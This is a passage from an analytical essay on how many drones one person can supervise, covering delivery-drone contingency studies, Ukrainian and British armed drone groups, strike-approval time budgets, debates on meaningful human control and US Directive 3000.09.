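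Their overall awareness scores were still above 92 percent, since only two of the 18 questions in a session depended on noticing the weather. They did better with 76 drones, but by then they had already experienced one change of weather. The experiment is good evidence that a pilot can watch a large, highly automated fleet without being overloaded, but it does not show that she will notice the one event that requires her to act.

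The experiment doesn't show what the FAA allows, either. The researchers set a "PIC ratio" (pilot in command) of 200 for the larger fleet, but this setting only controls how many drones the simulator puts in the air. The test area also had more drones than the pilots normally supervise.

### Fifteen aircraft to monitor, three to use

A series of Israeli experiments produced very different limits for different parts of the same job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) first asked five experienced military drone operators only to monitor simulated aircraft systems, such as engines and radio links.

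Operators using a paper checklist to monitor five aircraft took five minutes to check each one and could not imagine adding a sixth. The researchers then marked every reading as normal, doubtful or faulty and put all the aircraft on one screen. Operators then noticed most faults within about five seconds, even with ten aircraft. When the researchers combined the readings into a few symbols, operators managed 15 to 17 aircraft, though in one version they reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th arrived.

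The often-cited figure of 15 aircraft is therefore a limit for noticing faults. Finding the cause of a fault still took an average of 13 minutes. When the researchers added graphs of each reading over time, operators found the cause in less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases, but the number of aircraft each could supervise fell to ten. Operators used the graphs to investigate faults, which took time away from monitoring.

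The limit was much lower when operators had to use the aircraft's cameras. They kept a vehicle in view for a larger share of the time with two aircraft following it than with one. But when they had three aircraft and had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven of the ten operators gave up before the end. This is why it is doubtful that a police officer could watch four emergencies at once, because although her drones may fly themselves as well as the 15 aircraft did, she would still have four videos to follow.

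Porat and colleagues then compared single operators with teams, rather than trying to raise the ratio. The operators watched vehicles enter and leave a building, and the results depended on how much the cameras' views overlapped. Two people with two aircraft did no better than one person with both. The pairs more often reported the same vehicle twice, and they took ten minutes to settle into the task, compared with six for single operators.

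With three aircraft, the team missed 1 percent of the vehicles leaving the building, compared with 3 percent for a lone operator who had extra software tools. But a quarter of the team's reports were duplicates. With four aircraft, lone operators felt lost and in some cases watched three or fewer of the videos. Teams of four talked constantly and still duplicated each other's work.

The researchers concluded that one person does better than a team when the cameras show related scenes, and that a team does better when the scenes are separate. They recommend that each operator normally control two aircraft and take on a third when needed.

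A team can also divide the work by task. In a test with ground robots along a border fence, three people took nine seconds to spot a hazard when each was also driving one robot. When they only watched the cameras, they took 4.5 seconds, even with five robots each. The test had only three participants, but it suggests that a team with five robots may do better with one person watching and several driving than with five people each doing both.

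### Ten drones coming back at once

Suppose a pilot supervises 30 delivery drones, and each needs a minute of her time every two hours. She is busy for 15 minutes of every hour, so her utilization is 25 percent. Then a thunderstorm closes the landing site in the east of the city and ten drones turn back at once. She needs 90 seconds per drone to check the battery, find a free landing site and approve a route. Each drone has to receive its new destination within six minutes, or its battery will not last.

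Redirecting all ten drones would take her 15 minutes. In six minutes she can redirect only four, so the other six come down wherever they are.

The storm hardly changes the pilot's average workload. In an eight-hour shift, it adds 15 minutes to two hours of routine work, which raises her utilization from 25 to 28 percent. A designer planning for the average could assign her 84 drones under the 70 percent rule. But if a storm can turn back a third of her fleet and she can save only four drones, a designer planning for the storm should assign her no more than 12.

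The usual queueing formula doesn't help, because it assumes that requests arrive independently, but a storm, closed airspace or a failed network affects many drones at once.

The software from Audronis and Abramovitz's company has a similar weakness. If the system loses contact with its drones, they all stop and hover, and a person can then land them one at a time. This prevents collisions, but one network failure leaves all the drones that had been flying themselves waiting for the same pilot while their batteries run down.

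#### Spare staff

Three people could redirect the ten drones in six minutes if they were already following the flights. Two could take four drones each, and the third could take the other two. If the pilot's two helpers had to come from another room and needed two minutes to understand the situation, they would have time for only two drones each. With the pilot's four, that makes eight, so she would need a third helper for the last two.

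Spare staff have little to do on most days and get bored, so a company would want several pilots to share them. This works if each of ten pilots covers a different city, because a storm rarely hits two cities at once. If the ten pilots supervise 300 drones over the same city, a storm that sends back a third of the drones produces 100 requests, and all ten pilots need help at once.

#### Handover

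The helpers can only relieve the pilot if she can hand drones over quickly. If she spends 30 seconds explaining each drone's situation, handing over six takes three minutes, and she could have redirected two herself in that time. It would be better to agree in advance that in an emergency another pilot takes all the drones east of the river, and to have the software transfer them together with their routes and battery levels.

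Both pilots also have to know who is responsible for each drone. The duplicate reports in Porat's teams did little harm, but two pilots sending the same drone to different landing sites could do a lot of harm. It would be worse still if neither dealt with a drone because each thought the other had.

Handovers are also part of normal operations. In a NASA study of large uncrewed cargo aircraft, Wolter and Davikoff asked experts to talk through scenarios in which several pilots shared the aircraft, and found handovers in every phase of flight. People who hand over aircraft every day will probably do it better in an emergency such as a storm.

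NASA has also simulated a situation similar to the storm. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, 2023) uses data from a study in which each pilot supervised 12 food delivery drones over San Diego. When part of the airspace closed suddenly, for example because of a fire, the pilot had to reroute two or four drones. In the scenario, a fleet manager oversaw several such pilots.

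Chandarana and colleagues want software to recognize when a pilot is overloaded and suggest handing some of her drones to a colleague until her workload falls. Their models predicted whether a pilot's rating on a workload question was high or low. They were right 64 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the question, compared with about half the time for guessing. The researchers tried many combinations of measurements on only ten pilots and reported the best, so the models would probably do worse with new pilots.

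The most consistently useful measurement was how long the pilot took to send a drone its first new route. In the storm, no one would know this until she had redirected the first drone and used a quarter of her six minutes. A simpler rule, such as calling for help whenever more than four drones turn back, would work immediately.

#### Automatic landing

Automatic landing helps most because it removes work rather than passing it to someone else. If six or more of the ten drones can find a free site and land by themselves, the pilot can deal with the rest in time. Skydio's drones, for instance, can fly home when the battery is low and land in a designated safe zone if they can't reach their dock. Wing's pilots can mainly stop new departures, which keeps the problem from growing but doesn't help with drones already in the air.

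If each drone lands successfully on its own 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, more than four of the ten will need the pilot in only about one storm in 16,000. She could then supervise 30 drones, and perhaps many more.

But the failures may also have a common cause. All ten drones may choose the same site when it has room for only three, or the storm may cut the connection that tells them which sites are free. If this happens in one storm out of 50, the pilot has to take back control of all ten drones in that storm, however reliable each drone is on its own. A company that relies on automatic landing should test it with all the drones returning at once and the nearest sites closed. If the test fails, the company still needs either enough trained people within reach to land ten drones in six minutes, or fewer drones per pilot.

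## Armed drone groups: which decisions the operator still makes

In September 2025, reporters described Ukrainian troops attacking Russian trenches with small groups of drones that coordinated part of the attack among themselves. A group usually had one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and ran software from a company called Swarmer. In Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*, an officer said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times. Other units had reportedly flown eight drones at once, and Swarmer claims successful tests with up to 25.

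### Three drones in combat, 25 in tests

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a crew of a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator sets a zone for the group to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort the mission. The software times each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software registers the target as destroyed.

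It is unclear whether the operator finds and marks the targets in the video herself or the software does. If the software does, she chooses from a list and may never look closely at anything that isn't on it.

The ratio of three drones to one operator also leaves out most of the crew. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the software cut the crew from nine people to three. With three drones, that is still one drone per person, not counting anyone who prepares the drones for flight. At a 2024 demonstration described in OODA Loop's *The Robots Are Coming*, the man in charge said his job took only three button presses, but five engineers had first spent about 20 minutes getting the five drones ready.

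Kupriienko says preparation is the main limit. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), he says one operator could control 20 drones or more, but actual numbers have been lower so far. Radio networks are another limit. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded them, and for this reason some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years. The software's maximum of 690 drones, reported by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, therefore doesn't show how many one person can supervise in combat.

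Observers also disagree about how common these groups are. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a battlefield staple. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says no one has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine and instead describes current technology as "single operator, multi-platform". Groups of three fit that term better than "swarm". Swarmer's total of more than 82,000 combat missions doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show how many involved more than one drone.

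None of these accounts gives figures for operators' workload, their awareness of what the drones were doing, or the number of wrong strikes they stopped. A hundred missions by one unit are good evidence that a trained crew can use the system, but not that its operator would catch a mistake.

### Eight quadcopters and 35 large aircraft

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) describes a test in Wales in which British companies flew a group of eight quadcopters. Two drones scouted ahead while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armored column. After the drones located the targets, a human operator gave permission to attack, and the drones carried out a simulated bombing.

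Swarm Aero, an American company, claims a much higher ratio for Gamera, an aircraft with a wingspan of about 22 meters that it presented in September 2026. According to Chip.pl's *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów. Gamera chce zastąpić legendarne wojskowe uzbrojenie* (2026), one operator is supposed to manage up to 35 of them. The operator sets the mission's goals, and software called Legion divides up the tasks and coordinates the aircraft. Each aircraft has seven mounting points for weapons or other equipment, so one person could be responsible for 245 mounting points. In a US Navy exercise in 2026, one operator used Legion to coordinate several kinds of aircraft and vessels, which supports the general approach but not the claim that one person can manage 35 Gameras.

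| Group | Drones per operator | Evidence | The person decides | The software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | 3 | Combat | Search zone, target, strike, abort | Which bomber attacks, when, and when to stop |
| British quadcopters | 8 | Test with simulated strikes | Permission to attack | How to find, track and bomb the targets |
| Gamera with Legion | up to 35 | Company claim | Mission goals | Who does what, and in what order |

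The accounts of the British test and of Gamera contain no human-performance data either. The US Department of War may soon publish some. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator program is a contest worth up to $100 million for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload. It also reports that the department will release the results after the contest. In Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a Navy SEAL working on the program says that it puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations." Whether it does depends on which decisions reach the operator, and a low workload could mean that very few do.

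### Seven decisions in a group strike

A strike by a group of drones involves at least seven kinds of decision. The table shows who makes them in a mission like the Ukrainian one.

| Decision | Example | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Drive the enemy out of a trench line | People, before launch | Once |
| Area | Which zone to search | Operator | Once or a few times |
| Target | Which position to bomb | Operator | Once per target |
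| Vehicle | Which bomber goes | Software | Once per attack |
| Timing | When it attacks | Software | Once per attack, to the second |
| Replacement | Which drone takes over from one that fails | Software | Whenever a drone drops out |
| Abort | Whether to stop | Operator | Rarely, but urgently |

As each operator supervises more drones, the first decisions to move to software are timing, choice of vehicle and replacement. In simpler systems, software still only flies the drones. A Ukrainian system called Pasika brings drones to an area, where they circle until the operator orders them to strike targets she has identified. A Russian source quoted by the Institute for the Study of War claims that one operator can switch between several attack drones while the others cruise by themselves. In both systems, the operator has to handle every attack, so her work grows with the number of drones.

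As the group grows, timing is the first decision to become unmanageable for the operator, because drones can get in one another's way. The number of pairs that have to stay apart rises from three with three drones to 300 with 25. The drones also already hold the information needed to choose among them, such as battery level and remaining bombs, which the operator would have to read off a screen one drone at a time.

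Limited radio contact is another reason to leave timing to the drones. Swarmer's operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, to make jamming harder. She can't tell one bomber to wait eight seconds for another if she can't send another message for 40 seconds.

Mistakes in timing are also usually less serious than mistakes in choosing a target. If the wrong bomber goes first, both probably still attack the trench that the operator chose, but if she chose the wrong trench, good timing makes the attack on it more effective. That may be why Ukrainian developers have left target selection to people. In trials described in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Showcases Advanced Drone Swarm Technology*, seven manufacturers demonstrated drone groups, and the operator's main job was to select the target and authorize the attack.

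The operator can keep selecting targets until the group finds them faster than one person can judge them. Jamming is another reason to hand over that decision, even with a single drone. In a demonstration by BAE Systems Bofors in early 2026, one drone found several possible targets, ranked an armored engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone needed no radio contact, so jamming could not stop it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, with a pilot standing by only in case of failure. People had still set the mission's parameters, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

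The test used only one drone, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that still generally need an operator to identify targets. But the test does show that software can take over target selection without any increase in the number of drones per operator.

People will probably still choose the objective and the area after other decisions have been automated. They make these two choices only once or twice in a mission, whether it has three drones or 300, so automating them would save hardly any time.

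#### How much force, and with which bomb

The operator orders the attack, but the software's damage assessment determines how many bombs fall. A Swarmer bomber may carry as many as 25 small bombs, and the bombers attack until the software registers the target as destroyed. A single order sending two bombers against one trench could therefore release as few as two bombs or as many as 50.

The software can also make a decision about weapons when it replaces a drone. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck parked 40 meters from a house, knowing that the assigned drone carries a small bomb. That drone crashes, and the software sends one with a much larger bomb, which puts the people in the house at greater risk. A designer could prevent this by making the approval cover a maximum blast radius as well as a target, and requiring the operator to approve any replacement that exceeds it.

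#### An abort that arrives a minute late

If the operator can transmit only once a minute, she waits 30 seconds on average, and up to a minute, to send an order to abort. At 20 meters per second, a bomber covers 600 meters in 30 seconds and 1.2 kilometers in a minute. She has the authority to stop the attack throughout the flight, but she can't stop it after her last chance to transmit before the bomber reaches its target.

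How the drones coordinate also affects how an operator can stop them. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), Paul Scharre distinguishes swarms that have a central controller or a hierarchy from those in which the vehicles reach a consensus or simply react to one another. Stopping a central controller may be enough to stop the swarm. If each drone reacts to its neighbors, every drone has to receive the order to stop, and one that misses it may continue or even draw others along.

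### Twenty-five approvals in ten minutes

Suppose 25 drones search an area and find 25 possible targets in ten minutes, and the operator must approve each strike. She has 24 seconds for each decision if she does nothing else. To stay at 70 percent utilization, the disputed rule of thumb from the missile experiment, she can spend about 17 seconds on each.

In those 17 seconds, the operator has to find the object in the picture, decide whether it is a military target, look for civilians and friendly troops nearby, check the proposed weapon, and answer. In the 24-robot search, people who set the routes took about 19 seconds to mark a victim, a task that did not involve deciding whether to kill anyone. Some of that time was probably spent searching.

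The operator will also have other work. If handling stopped drones and radio calls takes three of the ten minutes, the 70 percent limit leaves only 240 seconds for approvals, or less than ten seconds each.

Targets are also likely to appear in clusters, because soldiers and vehicles travel in groups. If ten appear at once and each takes her 17 seconds, she finishes the last one almost three minutes after it appeared. By then, a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour would be nearly two kilometers away. Unless the drone has been following it, she would be approving an attack based on an old picture.

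The cluster of ten targets is a bigger problem under management by exception, where a strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. With the 30-second veto window from the four-aircraft strike simulation, she could examine one target and about three quarters of the next before the window closed on all ten. At least eight strikes would go ahead without her having looked at the targets, and the log would list all ten as attacks she had not vetoed.

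The operator could instead approve targets in groups. Five approvals of five targets each would give her 84 seconds per decision within the same limit, but that is still 17 seconds per target. She gains time only if looking at one target tells her something about the others, as it would with five tanks in a column. Group approval also makes it easier to miss an ambulance among the five vehicles.

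It is better to start with the time a proper decision takes. If it takes a minute, one operator working at 70 percent utilization can make seven decisions in ten minutes, so 25 targets in that time need four operators. An army with only one operator could search a smaller area, or let the drones circle longer before attacking, which uses up their batteries. Otherwise it has to accept less careful decisions and should admit that the approvals are not a thorough check.

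### One plan out of 120

An operator may also approve an entire plan at once. Five drones can be assigned to five targets, one to each target, in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The software may compare all 120 and show the operator only the one it rates best.

The software chooses the best plan by a rule that somebody wrote long before the mission. Suppose the rule is to minimize the time until the last strike. The fastest plan takes four minutes and sends the drone with the largest bomb to the target closest to a school. Another plan takes five minutes and sends that drone to a target in an empty field. The operator would probably prefer the slower plan, but the software shows her only the faster one, and nothing about it looks wrong. To reject it, she would have to suspect that a better plan existed and find it herself while five drones waited.

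All 120 pairings also involve attacking all five targets. If the operator may leave out targets and hold back drones, there are 1,546 possibilities, including doing nothing. When a screen offers only one pairing and an "approve" button, the 1,426 possibilities that leave out at least one target have already been excluded. In some missions, the most important decision is whether to attack the fifth target at all, and the operator is not asked to make it.

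Showing the operator more plans helps only up to a point. Ten drones can be paired one-to-one with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways, and even 120 plans would be too many to compare in 17 seconds. The software could show three or four that differ in ways she cares about, such as the fastest, the one with the least risk to civilians, and one that leaves out the most doubtful target. It should also show the rule it used to rank them, so that she can change it if it doesn't suit the mission.

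Even then, whoever chooses the three or four plans has considerable power over the result. The programmer who decides that risk to civilians warrants a separate plan may influence more strikes than any operator. An army should therefore count the people who write and approve the ranking rule among those who control the drones, and record which rule was in use at each strike.

### Commanding subordinates or signing off a list

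Defenders of group control can point out that commanders have never approved every shot. A platoon leader orders an attack on a trench, and the soldiers decide who fires and when. Similarly, for more than 20 years troops have been able to fire British Brimstone missiles in a salvo, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the next missile the second-highest, and so on. On this view, authority stays with the person who sets the limits, and it matters little that software fills in the details.

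The US government took a similar position in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that human judgment over the use of force requires people to be involved broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require them to control it manually.

Setting limits in advance also gives people more time to decide. A commander who spends an hour planning a mission with 25 strikes has 144 seconds per strike, more than eight times what the operator has during the flight. She can consult a lawyer and study maps without drones running out of battery. *GURU*, a paper by a company that develops such software, proposes an architecture in which people set the goals and constraints in advance, trained models suggest actions, and a separate rules engine blocks any action that breaks a hard limit. The company reports coordinating simulated teams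 of 200 aircraft, but simulating the aircraft doesn't show how well people can supervise them.

The comparison with soldiers is flawed because a soldier understands why the officer wants the trench and can hold fire when someone comes out carrying a child. A soldier can also question an order, refuse an unlawful one, and stand trial for a crime. Software that recognizes vehicles can do none of this, so the commander would have to anticipate a case like the child's and write a rule for it.

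The comparison with a salvo is stronger, but only when the drones attack quickly. Missiles fired at a column of tanks arrive soon afterward, so the scene has little time to change. Drones that circle over a town for half an hour may attack people who weren't there when the commander set the limits. Setting a shorter time and a smaller area would reduce this risk, but it would also give up much of the advantage of drones that can wait and search.

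#### What makes control meaningful

Critics of group control often use the phrase "meaningful human control," which the British organization Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed minimum conditions for it in 2014. Under these conditions, the person must be fully aware of the target area and able to respond to changes there. The person must also take an active part in the decision, with enough time to consider the target and the likely harm to others, and have a way to stop the attack quickly.

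By this standard, the Ukrainian operator with one trench and one scout may well have meaningful control before the bombers leave, but she has less afterward, when an abort command can take a minute to reach them. The operator with 25 approvals has too little time to meet the standard, and very probably too little awareness. Her approval would be nominal, meaning that each strike legally or procedurally requires it but it has little effect on which strikes happen.

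*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2015) cautions against a standard that people have never met with ordinary weapons. Artillery crews, for example, fire at places they can't see, on someone else's word. The paper proposes that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to know the attack is lawful, and that the military tests the weapon and trains its users properly. This is more realistic, but it's still doubtful that 17 seconds is enough for an informed decision about an unfamiliar object. The comparison with artillery is also limited, because a crew knows where its shells should land, while a group of drones may be choosing where to strike.

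*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for it.

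Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A group of drones could meet the tracking condition without an operator's approval if it reliably holds fire when an ambulance arrives, but it fails the condition if it attacks the ambulance, even if an operator approved the attack. This approach is useful for large groups because it focuses on how the drones would respond if the situation changed, which an army can test, rather than on whether an operator approved each strike.

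Responsibility for a failure is hard to trace when it is spread over many people. The planner set the zone, the operator accepted the plan, a programmer wrote the ranking rule, and a commander decided that one operator was enough for 25 drones. Each could truthfully say that someone else understood the part that failed. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

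As the defenders argue, approving every strike is not the only form of control. For a brief attack on clearly military vehicles in an empty area, good limits may protect civilians better than 25 hurried approvals. But the critics are right that a hurried approval is a weak safeguard. Looser limits leave more to the operator's judgment, so each approval needs more time. An army can't reasonably justify loose limits by pointing to an operator who has 17 seconds to decide.

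### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not limit how many vehicles one operator may supervise or how many approvals an operator may give per hour, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

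Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If American forces used the Ukrainian three-drone system, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the trench. The Swedish drone would probably count as autonomous in the mode where it ranked its own targets.

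The Pentagon requires a special review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding, but generally not for semi-autonomous ones. It exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It thus already accepts that operators can run out of time, at least in defense.

These categories don't account for how carefully the operator decides. The operator with 25 approvals decides to attack each target, so the system seems to qualify as semi-autonomous whether she takes two minutes or two seconds. An army could raise the ratio from three drones per operator to 25 without changing the legal category, even though her judgment would become much less careful.

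Other parts of the directive could limit the ratio indirectly. Weapons have to complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or prompt for further input. Trained operators have to be able to understand the controls, which must show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Weapons also have to undergo realistic testing, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for a test in which one operator handles 25 targets in ten minutes, including a cluster of ten. If the operator approved most of the wrong targets, the reviewer could justifiably call the level of judgment inappropriate, but the directive leaves that conclusion to the reviewer.

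A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle also has to be designed so that it does not select new targets by itself if it loses contact. If one drone in a group takes over another's job, it would be allowed to attack the same trench, but not a second trench that the operator had not selected.

The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than overhauling them. There is no binding international rule either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the countries that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on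 unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Under such a ban, it would matter a great deal whether an operator who takes a few seconds to approve an attack on a trench has really selected the people in it.

### Which wrong strikes a supervisor could notice

A drone group can depart from the commander's intent because of an error, because the enemy has deceived it, or because its goal poorly described what the commander wanted. A supervisor's chances of noticing are quite different in each case.

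Some errors are easy for the operator to see, such as a drone leaving its zone, which appears on the map and can trigger a software alarm. An attack on the wrong object is harder to catch, because the operator has to look at the right camera image before the bomb falls.

Errors in coordination can look like correct behavior. Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colors so that they can recognize one another and attack targets in order. If a drone sees the one ahead miss, it takes over that target. But if it loses sight of the drone ahead, it may attack out of turn and put the drones behind it out of order too. In both cases, a supervisor watching the map would see a drone turn toward another drone's target. She would have to know whether the earlier attack had missed to tell whether something had gone wrong.

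Deception is harder to detect when the supervisor relies on the same information as the drones. If the enemy transmits false GPS signals, a drone flying over the wrong village can report that it is on course, and the supervisor's map will show the same. A wooden tank that the drone misidentifies as real may also fool her, since she sees the same camera image. She can detect the deception only with an independent source, such as a heat sensor, another drone's view from the side, or a report from nearby troops. Requiring more approvals doesn't help if they are all based on the same false information.

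Badly specified goals may be the hardest errors for a supervisor to notice, because the drones do exactly what they were told. Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies from reaching the front and orders the group to destroy as many trucks as possible. The drones attack 20 parked trucks, which are easier to hit, while a convoy drives past. Every target is a truck inside the zone, so no alarm sounds, and the count of destroyed trucks keeps rising. A supervisor would notice the problem only if she asked whether supplies were still getting through, and nothing on the screen would prompt her to ask.

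A rules engine like the one in *GURU* could reliably stop a drone from attacking outside its zone if the drone's position reading is correct. It would not stop an attack on a wooden decoy tank if the rules allow attacks on tanks, and it would help enforce any goal, good or bad. The Pentagon's plan to let commanders state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language could make goals quicker to correct but also easier to leave vague. Before launch, the software could show a few examples of what it would and would not attack under the order. A commander who saw parked trucks listed first among the targets would probably change the wording.

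The operator also has to notice a problem in time to act. Suppose a bomber is 90 seconds from its target when it starts to go wrong, and the operator can transmit once a minute. She waits 30 seconds on average to transmit, which leaves her 60 seconds to notice the problem and decide. In the worst case, she has 30 seconds. When people supervised four simulated strike aircraft, problems they didn't notice went unaddressed for more than four minutes on average.

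An army could plant all three kinds of fault in an exercise with dummy bombs and compare how many of each kind operators stopped when supervising three, eight and 25 drones. If they stopped nearly all the stray drones but almost none of the strikes on wooden tanks, more time to approve each target would help little, and the money would be better spent on a second kind of sensor.
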